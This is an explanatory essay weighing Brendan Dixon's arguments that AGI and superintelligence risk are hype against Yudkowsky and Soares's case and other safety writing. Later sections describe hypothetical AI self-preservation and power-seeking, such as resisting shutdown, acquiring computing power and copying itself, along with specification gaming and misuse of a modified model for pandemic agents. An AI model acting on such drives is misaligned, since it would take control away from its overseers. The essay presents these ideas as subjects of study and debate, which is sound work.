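# Brendan Dixon on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence risk as hype

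## Who Brendan Dixon is and what the charge of hype covers

Brendan Dixon is a software architect who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for Mind Matters, a news and commentary site. Since 2018 he has argued there that a machine with general, human-like intelligence is not coming, that fear of a superintelligent machine is fantasy, and that the real danger is people trusting unreliable systems that companies oversell. He makes this case most fully in a four-part review, from October 2025, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill us all. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

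Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, so a program that beats every chess player but can do nothing else does not qualify. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a catastrophe from which civilisation recovers does not count. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*, the first part of the review, Dixon describes the problem as how to ensure that the AIs we build are "for us and not against us".

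Most of Dixon's recent writing is about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical model with a vast number of adjustable values. It learns from text to predict the next token, a unit of text that may be a whole word or part of one.

### Career and publisher

Dixon first worked on AI at IBM in the 1980s, building an expert system to help diagnose software problems. Builders of expert systems try to draw out the rules human specialists use to solve problems and write them into a program that applies them to new cases. "We failed. Miserably," Dixon recalled in *What Chatbots Have Achieved, and What They Haven't — and Can't* (2024). The trouble was that people often do not know what they know until they need to use it. Dixon later worked as a principal engineer and development manager at large companies, including Microsoft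 and Amazon, and at numerous start-ups, mostly on other kinds of software.

Dixon is an experienced engineer who saw an earlier generation of AI disappoint, but is not a researcher who trains today's models. Dixon also claims no special authority on consciousness. "I am not a philosopher of mind," Dixon writes in *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025), the third part of the review, adding that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares is one.

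Dixon is also a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes Mind Matters. According to the site's *About* page, the Center belongs to the non-profit Discovery Institute in Seattle. Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, directs the Center, and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits the written articles.

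The Bradley Center's *About the Center* page says its mission is to explore AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the belief that human beings differ in kind from machines. The Center also warns there against an "idolatry" that would make machines our masters, and lists among its interests the parts of human creativity that no algorithm can reproduce. One Mind Matters article states the Center's position that AI "will never become conscious" and will never truly be autonomous.

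The parent body, the Discovery Institute, dates from 1990 and is best known for campaigning for intelligent design, the idea that a designing intelligence, not unguided evolution, accounts for living things. Scientists regard intelligent design as pseudoscience. The institute says the mission of its Center for Science and Culture is to advance the understanding that people and nature result from design "rather than a blind and undirected process".

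None of this refutes Dixon, whose arguments depend on whether their premises are true. But his publisher starts from the conviction that machines cannot equal people, so it was always likely to welcome his conclusion that AGI is not coming. Its approval is therefore not independent support for that conclusion.

### Three claims under one word

People who dismiss talk about AI as "hype" may be denying any of these:

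1. Someone will build AGI.
2. A superintelligence could destroy humanity.
3. Today's AI products do what their sellers say.

Each can be true or false without the others. Dixon reports in *The Chatbots' Most Dangerous Correlations* (2025) that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like), believes AGI will arrive someday but insists that LLMs cannot get there. Marcus thus accepts the forecast of AGI while rejecting much of the sales talk about present products. Conversely, a face-recognition system could work exactly as its maker promised and still be no evidence that a general intelligence is on the way.

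The claim about destruction is conditional. It concerns what a superintelligence could do if somebody built one, so it can be true even if nobody ever does. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has this form. AGI might also arrive and turn out to be harmless. Some critics who dismiss the apocalypse still expect AI to change a great deal. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and calls the Terminator scenario a distraction. But it also expects armies to turn AI into weapons, and cites a prediction that AI may in the long run displace 47 percent of US jobs.

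Dixon rejects all three claims, some more firmly than others. In the December 2025 article, Dixon responds to Marcus's belief in eventual AGI with only "I disagree". Two months earlier, in *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse* (2025), the last part of the review, Dixon was more cautious, writing that no one knows "if, or when, it will arrive" and that no one really understands what AGI and superintelligence mean. Dixon rejects the extinction claim without such caution: "No superintelligent AI is going to destroy all humanity." Dixon agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI poses a serious risk, but thinks the risk comes from how people use it.

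Dixon argues that AI products are oversold, not that they are worthless. In the 2024 article, Dixon credits LLMs with solving, in many cases, the problem that sank the IBM project, which was how to capture, encode and apply knowledge. LLMs scan what people have already written, rather than interviewing experts, and build up relationships between terms. Dixon calls the result brilliant in places, but denies that the machines understand any of it or that their output deserves the trust their makers invite.

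Keeping the claims apart matters because evidence against one does not automatically count against another. A chatbot that invents a court case embarrasses the company that sold it, but the error is weak evidence about machines that nobody has built yet, unless it comes from something those machines must share. Dixon thinks it does, on the grounds that an LLM is fundamentally a store of statistical correlations and more training will not cure the mistakes that result. Dixon's case depends heavily on this premise, because it links criticism of current products to a prediction about future machines.

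Critics often also accuse those who warn about AI of self-interest. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Jones applies it to people such as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and, by Jones's account, put a 10 percent chance on AI killing all humans within about a decade. Dixon reserves the charge of self-interest for the people who run Silicon Valley. In the review, Dixon likens Yudkowsky and Soares to magicians who make an audience look the wrong way, but grants that they are sincere and mentions that Soares has stopped paying into a retirement account because he does not expect the world to be around.

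### What Dixon has written, and when

Dixon wrote about intelligence for the site Evolution News and Science Today in 2016 and 2017, before joining the debate at Mind Matters. The first article for Mind Matters to take on superintelligence directly was *The "superintelligent AI myth"*, in November 2018. Dixon's author page lists several others from the same period. In one, Dixon forecast an AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse after AI fails to meet expectations. In another, Dixon renamed artificial intelligence "Superficial Intelligence". In a third, on Waymo's robotaxis, Dixon pointed out that the cars still carried a human just in case, and remarked that hype serves only "the early investors hoping to get their cash back".

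By December 2019, in *Just a light frost—or AI winter?*, Dixon believed the forecast was coming true. He cited downbeat remarks by leading researchers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, including Yoshua Bengio's observation that machines learn "in a very narrow way". His other articles from that time were lighter and covered failed pizza robots, computer-made jazz and the fuselage robots that Boeing sidelined.

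After ChatGPT was released in late 2022, Dixon's criticism shifted to large language models (LLMs). In the May 2024 article he called them "pattern catchers", a phrase he used again in 2025. He meant that they pick up simple patterns, such as the order of subject, verb and object, then patterns built from those, up to abstract concepts in mathematics, philosophy and law. He concluded that LLMs can surprise us but cannot create, and that relying heavily on them would pull human writing towards the average.

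The review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* followed in October 2025, in four parts on successive days. The first part covers the history of the idea and summarizes the book. The second, *Fearing the Terminator* (2025), subtitled "Does Current Tech Warrant the Doomsaying?", deals with how LLMs work. The third discusses whether a machine could have a mind, and the fourth covers harms that AI has already done. In December 2025 Dixon returned to LLMs in the article on Marcus, warning that bad actors can steer them and that users should not give them "blind trust".

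The December 2025 piece is Dixon's latest known article. His case therefore covers AI only up to 2025, and any test of it against newer systems has to rely on what he said before they existed.

### Accelerationists and Doomers

Dixon opens the review by sorting the leading figures of Silicon Valley into "two broad, somewhat overlapping categories", Accelerationists and Doomers. Accelerationists believe that AGI or superintelligence could bring about a utopia, and want to race toward it with as little regulation as possible. Dixon's examples are Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Doomers fear widespread harm. Dixon places the physicist Max Tegmark and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in this group, along with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. He notes that most Doomers still want to go ahead, aware of the risks, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want the pursuit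 to stop.

Dixon faults both camps for taking it for granted that a machine can have a mind. He traces this assumption to the founders of the field, who saw the brain as a collection of switches much like their new computers. If the mind is only a by-product of the brain, building an artificial one seems natural. In the 1950s it seemed so easy that the organisers of the Dartmouth project proposed to make a significant advance with ten men in one summer. Yudkowsky's career shows how easily someone can move from one camp to the other. His institute originally aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and began warning against it only later, as he grew pessimistic about alignment.

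Apart from the assumption they share, Dixon also criticises each side separately. He says the Accelerationists hold a low view of human beings and make self-serving promises, and that the Doomers draw attention to an imaginary catastrophe while real people come to harm. This criticism closely follows the Bradley Center's programme, which opposes both "techno-utopians" and "techno-dystopians".

Musk's placement shows a weakness in the scheme. *Apocalyptomania*, an essay that disputes Musk's fears, recounts a 2017 speech in which he told the National Governors Association that AI is an "existential risk". He also wanted governments to start regulating it at once, the opposite of what Dixon says Accelerationists want. Mind Matters' own July 2018 article *AI machines taking over the world?* named Musk, with Stephen Hawking, among those who market doomsday scenarios. Dixon's phrase "somewhat overlapping"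 leaves room for such a case, but a single line from Accelerationist to Doomer cannot show both how dangerous someone thinks AI is and how fast that person wants to build it.

### The religious premises

Two of the early articles argue partly on religious grounds. One, from November 2018, discusses an essay in which François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued against an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. Chollet argued on secular grounds that intelligence depends on a body and a culture, and that above a certain level more of it seems to add little to what a person achieves. Dixon agreed, but objected that Chollet had not asked where the inborn abilities and the culture came from. He then called superintelligence "little more than a replacement 'god' for those uncomfortable with traditional theism".

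That remark is about why people believe in superintelligence. It may be accurate about some of them, but a forecast can serve as a religion for its believers and still come true.

In the December 2019 article, Dixon goes further and gives a reason why AGI should fail. He argues that researchers expected too much because they wrongly saw human intelligence as the product of an undirected accident, when in fact "Only a mind can create a mind." This is close to the Discovery Institute's stated philosophy that mind, not matter, is "the source and crown of creation". Taken literally, though, Dixon's claim does not rule out AGI, because engineers have minds and so might be able to create another. It does exclude a mind that arises with no one directing the process. But that is hard to apply to LLMs given Dixon's later account of them, since he insists in the second part of the 2025 review that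 engineers guide training through "a well-defined process".

Dixon's later work does not rely on the premise. In the October 2025 review, Dixon argues that LLMs gather correlations and never meaning, a technical claim about tokens and training that a reader of any religion or none can check. When discussing minds, Dixon accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's materialist view that there are no souls for the sake of argument, and tries to show that a machine mind would still be a leap of faith. The warnings about misplaced trust do not depend on theology either. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* makes much the same complaint without theology, pointing to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography.

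## Whether artificial general intelligence is coming

Dixon has two main reasons for thinking that AGI is not coming. The first is that LLMs store correlations between fragments of text, and he thinks nothing built that way can reason, create or mean anything. If he is right, no amount of further training will turn an LLM into a general intelligence. The second is that, over the history of AI, researchers and companies have promised far more than they delivered. This is weaker evidence, because it mainly bears on how far to trust their next promise.

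### Tokens and meaning

Dixon begins his argument about meaning, in the second part of his Mind Matters review, with a practical problem. A network trained on whole words would treat "word" and "words" as different items and need much more data to learn that they are related. A network trained on single characters would need more text than humanity has ever produced. Engineers compromise by using tokens, which Dixon describes as strings of three or four characters, and choose the set that best fits a sample of the training text.

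Dixon illustrates tokens with the word "therapist", which he splits into "thera" and "pist", though he adds that ChatGPT probably splits it differently. He argues that the pieces lack the meaning of the whole word. At the start of training, the network gives each token a long string of numbers, which act like coordinates on a map with many dimensions. Training adjusts the coordinates until correlated tokens lie close together. "Dog" ends up near "cat", although the network has no knowledge of either animal. Dixon concludes that it is "impossible, by definition" for a model to gather meaning, and that there is no reasoning without meaning.

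This does not follow, because a whole can have meaning even when its parts have none. The letters and sounds of "therapist" mean nothing on their own, yet people understand the word. Meaning may lie in how the parts combine, and combining them is most of what an LLM does. Its layers repeatedly revise the numbers for each token based on the tokens before it, so the numbers for "pist" after "thera" soon differ from those for "pist" in other contexts.

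The premise is also too weak to support the conclusion. Dixon writes that tokens are "by and large" meaningless, which allows for the many tokens that are whole words, especially common ones. A claim about most tokens cannot show that something is impossible by definition. If tokens were the obstacle, engineers could train on whole words and use more data. Dixon anticipates this in the next part of the Mind Matters review, where he grants, for the sake of argument, that models do capture meaning, and writes that "it actually doesn't matter", because he thinks a machine would still lack consciousness.

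A year earlier he had described the technology differently. In his 2024 Mind Matters article on chatbots, he wrote that training "captures the semantics of words", and illustrated this with a well-known piece of arithmetic:

king − male + female ≈ queen

Each word in the sum stands for its string of numbers. The sum works only if the step from "male" to "female" has roughly the same length and direction as the step from "king" to "queen". The numbers therefore record which words are near each other and also a relation that holds for more than one pair of words. In 2025 Dixon described a model as containing only "this is near that" correlations, which leaves out relations of this kind.

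A better objection is that words get their meaning from the world, but a model trained on text learns only from other words. In the December 2025 Mind Matters article, Dixon lists a lack of "world knowledge" among Gary Marcus's complaints about LLMs. In a test of his own, Dixon told ChatGPT that Eddy has 9,264,852 oranges and that Bobby has 3,745 more apples than Eddy, then asked how many apples Bobby has. The question cannot be answered because it does not say how many apples Eddy has, but ChatGPT added the two numbers and gave the total in apples. Dixon's explanation is that LLMs do well on prompts close to the patterns in their training text and often badly on other prompts.

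Christopher Summerfield, a professor at Oxford, disagrees with Dixon about what text can teach. In the podcast episode *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means*, he discusses his view that AI learned about reality from text alone, so a system does not need to see a cat to know what one is. A system's wrong answer to a sum about fruit does not show which of them is right. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that odd errors do not on their own show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent performance on one type of task does not show broad ability.

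Even if LLMs understand nothing, Dixon's argument has a gap, because AGI is defined by what a machine can do, however it does it. In an early Mind Matters article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Actually Superficial Intelligence*, Dixon drew on research suggesting that neural networks compress information quite differently from people, and concluded, "Humans are intelligent. Computers only fake it." But a computer that could fake intelligence across most intellectual tasks would be an AGI. Dixon accepts that correlations approximate meaning well enough to be useful, and only experiment can show how far the approximation goes.

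### Where Marcus and Dixon part

Marcus and Dixon make similar complaints about LLMs but draw different conclusions. Marcus thinks researchers will reach AGI by inventing other techniques. In *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* (Mind Matters, January 2020), Dixon quoted him as saying that current techniques "can only carry us so far" and that the industry needed "real innovation".

Dixon has to show that no machine of any design will achieve artificial general intelligence. His argument about tokens is not enough, because it applies only to systems that use something like tokens. He extends it to every modern neural network, including those that generate images, but a future system might have a different design. His other reasons concern where minds come from and whether machines could be conscious, which is a separate matter from what machines could do. Evidence that LLMs are limited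 therefore supports Marcus at least as well as Dixon.

### Regurgitation and the Riemann hypothesis

In the 2024 article Dixon called LLMs "regurgitation machines". He accepted that they produce connections nobody has seen before, but said they do so only by accident. Developers add some randomness so that the same question does not always get the same reply, and the result is occasionally surprising. He noted that rolling a pair of sixes five times in a row is also surprising, but not creative. He also argued that LLMs retain the average because they store whatever occurs most often. As evidence, he cited research finding that LLM help improved poor writers' work more than good writers'.

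Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can do more than copy, because an open problem has no existing proof to copy. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which are divisible only by one and themselves. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had found all the steps valid.

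Claude could not have repeated this from its training data, and probably did not find it by luck. A program could try steps at random and use Lean to keep the valid ones, much as Dixon imagines an LLM throwing things at a wall. But Lean only checks whether steps are valid, so someone or something had to choose which of the countless valid steps to follow towards the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge did some of that choosing. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account, in which he began in an easier setting and then steered the work towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a vital suggestion near the end. Dixon could fairly reply that a person supplied much of the creativity. He could also point to Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers. According to Romero (2026), in *AI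 Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Neither reply shows that Claude's contribution was an accident. A suggestion that helps late in a long proof has to fit everything before it, and a random suggestion is very unlikely to do that. The unreadable write-up fails to explain the proof, but the proof that Lean checked is still valid and new.

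One problem with Dixon's account is that it covers only one stage of training. Learning from text does favour what occurs often, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers in areas including mathematics and programming. A rare approach that works earns more reward than a common one that fails, so models no longer tend as strongly towards the average.

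### How general the models are

Dixon wrote in October 2025 that "there are no 'universal' AIs." He argued that engineers build, train and tune each system for one use, so a machine that picks out faces will fail at medical diagnosis. That is a good description of image and voice recognition, the examples he started from. He thought it also held for generative AI, and noted that OpenAI publishes several models, some trained to do well in maths or science contests.

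The writer Robin Sloan concludes that AGI is already here, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in January. Sloan lists landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaGo and AlphaFold, each trained for a particular purpose. Language models had a purpose too, Sloan writes, but the mechanism and scale of their training did something new, and the result is general.

That is a good answer to Dixon's remark about universal AIs, but Sloan uses "general" to mean broad. Matching people across most intellectual tasks requires more, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* implies that a proof in number theory cannot show that a model does it. Even within mathematics the result was uneven, since Alpöge got a valid proof but no readable explanation of it.

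Dixon can therefore fairly say that the Riemann proof does not demonstrate AGI. But he rules AGI out on the grounds that LLMs can only repeat or stumble, and that claim has proved false in mathematics.

### The record of promises

Dixon makes his historical argument most fully in *AI Winter Is Coming*, published by Mind Matters in 2018. Roughly every decade since the late 1960s, he wrote, a promising wave of AI has failed on real-world problems. Expert systems were not experts, translation programs failed to translate, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, then failed to give useful answers in medicine. Dixon also quoted carmakers' predictions for driverless cars, none of which came true on time. Elon Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the roads in 2018, General Motors expected one in 2019, and Ford had told people to expect one in 2021.

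This is a good reason to distrust the dates companies give for artificial general intelligence, but a much weaker reason to think it will never arrive. Some earlier efforts failed only because they came too early. The first translation programs disappointed their funders, for example, but computers now translate routinely.

In the 2018 article, despite its title, Dixon asked whether an AI winter was on the way and answered "I don't believe so". He reasoned that some systems were delivering what they promised and that people pay for what works. But in his December 2019 Mind Matters article, he recalled writing that hype would probably lead to another winter, and the subtitle began "It's nice to be right once in a while". A month later he wrote that neither a winter nor robot overlords were coming.

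No AI winter came, so Dixon was right in 2018 and January 2020 but wrong in between. In December 2019 he cited, among other evidence, a warning from Facebook's director of AI that companies should not expect to keep making progress just by building bigger systems, but much of the progress that led to ChatGPT came from doing that.

### Driverless cars

Dixon was firmer about self-driving cars. In May 2019, he wrote in Mind Matters' *News from the Real World of Self-Driving Taxis* that the best experts thought removing the driver was "at best, decades away". The following month, he gave fully autonomous vehicles "little to no chance of realization in the coming decades" in *True Believer Loses Faith in Fully Self-Driving Cars*. HillFaith, a religious blog for congressional staff, quotes that article and names him as its author in *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His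 Driver-less Cars Vision*. In December 2019, he wrote in Mind Matters' *Expert* of "the dying myth of self-driving cars replacing humans".

Six years after those forecasts, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reported more than a million fully autonomous rides a month. By September 2026 its service had reached 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, 50 per cent more than a year before. Dixon had objected in 2019 that Phoenix, where Waymo began, was flat, sunny and easy to drive in, but the new cities Compton lists include Denver and Tampa.

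Dixon could reply that he meant "fully autonomous" in a stricter sense. His May 2019 article explained the official scale of automation, on which a Level 4 car does all the driving under certain conditions and a Level 5 car never needs a human. Waymo's cars are Level 4 because they operate only in set service areas, and they still get help from people. Hubbard counts 161,824 times between July and September that remote staff assisted a car in California, about four for every 100 rides. If "fully autonomous" means Level 5, Dixon's forecast has until the 2040s or so to come true.

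But that reading does not fit his article, which quotes a report contrasting a system that keeps a human driver with the "fully" automated vehicles that Waymo and others wanted to build. Waymo's service is the kind of thing he predicted would not happen, and his other statement, about removing the driver, cannot be defended with a similar reading.

Dixon was right about how hard the last part of self-driving would be. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways on 11 November. Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the day after that another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and had filed a software recall covering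 3,871 vehicles.

Company promises remained unreliable too. In December 2025 Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. According to Popa, it was carrying a little over half that many in November. In his historical argument, Dixon counts only cases like this, where people expected too much. He expected too little in his own forecast about removing the driver, and a fair record has to include both kinds of error.

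Dixon's doubts about self-driving cars also fed his doubts about AGI. In the 2019 Mind Matters discussion *Are we risking a planetary AI intelligence explosion?*, he asked how AI could overtake humans by 2050 if autonomous cars had to wait until about 2030. Driverless taxis arrived before 2030, so the premise no longer holds. The comparison also works only if machines master skills in roughly the order of their difficulty for people, with driving well before research. In November 2026 Waymo's cars drove into a work zone that most learner drivers would have avoided, and about two weeks later Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These are different systems, but together they suggest that driving is a poor measure of how far away AGI is, so the spread of robotaxis is also little evidence that AGI is near.

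## Whether a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity

Dixon dismisses the danger mainly because he thinks a machine cannot have goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable machine will have goals in the only sense that matters for our survival.

### The argument of the book

In the first part of his Mind Matters review, Dixon reduces *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to three steps:

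1. Developers grow modern AI and do not craft it. People who craft something know how it works, but people who grow something as complex as an LLM do not.
2. Growers lose control over what the thing becomes. Evolution could have gone another way if chance events had differed, and so could an AI's training. Developers can push it in a direction they like, but they cannot guarantee alignment.
3. The resulting "alien minds" will develop desires and goals of their own and pursue them. They need not hate us. We would die as collateral damage.

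Dixon admits to skipping a lot of detail, and some of it matters. In his third step, goals appear in an AI much as they do in "any good organism". Yudkowsky and Soares instead derive them from ability, writing in *Resources for Chapter 3* on the book's website that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those AIs want things. By "want" they mean that the AI reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They leave open whether it would also have anything like human desires or feelings.

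They expect alien goals because of a distinction that *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* draws between two parts of intelligence, prediction and steering. Minds that get better at predicting the world tend to agree because they check their predictions against the same reality, but getting better at steering gives them no such reason to adopt the same goals. A machine could therefore understand people well and still aim at something terrible for them.

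The argument also requires a machine too powerful for anyone to stop. Dixon's summary leaves this out, and his objections are mostly about whether AI is grown and whether it can have goals.

### Gathered or grown

An LLM learns by repetition. The network predicts the next token in a piece of text, and a program measures the error. The program then calculates how a small change to each adjustable value, or parameter, would affect that error, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. Engineers write this procedure, but nobody writes the parameters' final values. Dixon says the largest models may have over a trillion parameters.

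Many people in the field describe AI systems as being grown. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, made a similar comparison in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), saying that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

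In the second part of the Mind Matters review, Dixon prefers the word "gathered", arguing that engineers guide a well-defined process that extracts correlations from text. But he concedes that Yudkowsky is right that engineers do not know what the parameters mean and cannot identify which of them led to a particular output.

That concession leaves most of the problem in place. A gardener also follows a definite procedure. If engineers cannot read the parameters, they cannot inspect a model and confirm that it has no dangerous tendencies. They have to judge it by its behaviour, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Researchers have begun to work out how models represent concepts and do some simple tasks, but this is a long way from a full inspection. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had solved the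 problem, researchers at the leading AI companies rejected the claim, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*

Still, people can control some things without understanding them. Farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The second step of the book's argument therefore depends on how reliably training produces the behaviour developers want, and calling models "grown" does not show how reliable it is. Dixon could have pressed this objection, but he relies instead on his claim that LLMs contain no meaning and so cannot have minds.

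### Goals and consciousness

In the third part of the Mind Matters review, Dixon argues that goals and desires require a sense of self, which in turn requires awareness. He explains awareness with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there must be something it is like to be you. Machines have no awareness, he argues, so they have no goals. The conclusion follows if the premises are true.

To defend the premise about machines, Dixon accepts materialism for the sake of argument and considers the two materialist views he calls dominant. One is emergence, which he says is "generally known as epiphenomenalism". As he describes it, we only think we are conscious, and our goals are labels we attach afterwards to actions our brain chemistry would have caused anyway.

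Philosophers distinguish emergence, epiphenomenalism and illusionism. Emergence means that an organised system has properties its parts lack, as water is liquid although no single molecule is. Many people who think the mind emerges from the brain also think the mind affects what we do. Epiphenomenalists hold instead that brain events cause experiences but experiences cause nothing, so the pain of touching a stove is real but does not make you pull your hand away. Illusionism is the separate claim that we only seem to be conscious.

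Yudkowsky and Soares are not epiphenomenalists. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, they write that subjective experience is real and has effects, as when the feeling of a sneeze leads someone to remark on how odd sneezes feel. If Dixon's description of their view were correct, it would weaken his own case. He writes that on this view the action would happen "label or no label". People would then have fought every war in history without goals in his sense, so a machine could also do great harm without such goals.

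Dixon next argues that we are conscious before we learn anything, so consciousness cannot come from learned patterns and must come from the brain's organic material. But he leaves out the possibility that consciousness comes from the structure a brain already has at birth, whatever that structure is made of. He also does not discuss functionalism, one of the main schools of materialism, which holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, so a machine could in principle have one.

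Dixon also considers panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic property of the world, like gravity. Many philosophers count it as an alternative to materialism. Dixon replies that nobody has reason to think the electrons in a computer are arranged in the right way to form a mind, or that a computer could receive a consciousness spread through the universe. His reply is fair, because even if consciousness is everywhere, it does not follow that a machine has a mind.

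But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on machines being conscious. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they say that their book does not discuss machine consciousness. Their best guess is that today's AIs are probably not conscious and that a superintelligence would not be either. Dixon could be right about all of this without refuting their argument, unless he also showed that goals require awareness.

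### Goals without feelings

A chess program has goals in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares need for their argument. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves, scored the resulting positions and chose the move with the best prospects. If Kasparov blocked one plan, it found another, so an observer could predict that it would keep playing towards a win without believing that it wanted to win.

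Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The rule fits on one line and has no step for consciousness. AIXI shows that planning and consciousness are different ideas, but it would need infinite computing power, so it does not show that engineers can build a superintelligence. To say that real machines can never plan well without awareness, Dixon would need evidence about how real planning works.

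Dixon's premise about the self also combines self-knowledge with feeling. A capable planner does need information about itself, such as what it can do and what would happen if it broke. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and expect a superintelligence to model itself extremely well. But that kind of self-knowledge need not involve any feeling.

Safety researchers argue that a machine with a wider view of the world than Deep Blue's would find that most goals require the same few things. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, points out that a machine cannot play good chess after someone turns it off, so a chess-playing goal gives it a reason to prevent that. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an earlier text on the same website, adds that a chess robot would benefit from more computing power, money for books and tutors, and copies of itself in other places. Dixon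 could object that Deep Blue never threatened anyone, but Deep Blue did not try any of this because its model of the world contained only a chessboard.

It is less certain how strong the tendency would be. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, writes that sufficiently advanced AI would develop such drives by default, whatever its objective or design. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says more cautiously that agents with problematic objectives would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over people. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in their review *Artificial Intelligence*, also say the argument holds under certain assumptions. The machine must have goals that a shutdown would affect, some way to prevent the shutdown, and no stronger goal that requires accepting it.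 For example, a system designed to work for an hour and then stop would have little reason to resist being shut down after that hour.

### Dixon's dilemma

In 2019 Mind Matters asked Dixon to comment on Krakovna's article, which had warned about a "value function" (a rule that scores each outcome) that omits something important. Dixon asked whether these machines are "just fancy programs" that work from what we give them or are truly intelligent. He added that only a strict materialist could believe that human values work like value functions.

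A machine could be both. Its intelligence is how well it finds ways to score highly, and its value function determines what scores highly. Krakovna gives the example of a self-driving car asked to reach the airport as fast as possible. If the score depends only on journey time, the car will accept any risk to pedestrians to save a second, and a more intelligent car will find more ways to save time. Computers already produce such surprises on a small scale. In one experiment Krakovna mentions, an evolutionary program was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, but it produced a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers.

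Dixon seems to assume that a truly intelligent machine would notice the omission and correct it. It might well notice, but Krakovna argues that a machine can understand what people value without adopting those values, much as people understand that evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce but still eat sugar for pleasure. This argument does not require human values to work like a value function.

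Dixon's question fits LLMs awkwardly, but for a different reason. Developers use scores to train an LLM, but the finished model does not look up a score before it acts. Nobody can say exactly what aims, if any, it learned from training. So an LLM is less like a program following a rule we gave it, and we again face the problem that nobody can read its parameters.

### Danger without a rogue machine

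Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this dispute gets too much attention. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it gives, whoever uses that power. He says people who find a rogue machine implausible then wrongly dismiss the existential risk as well.

Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to help it make a deadly virus. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. It tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people. Nielsen notes that Aum was more competent than many groups with similar aims, and he worries that a superintelligence would make such competence far more common. An aligned machine might refuse to help, but someone else could build or modify one that would not. Nielsen cites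 the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars modifying an openly available model to be much more helpful for making pandemic agents.

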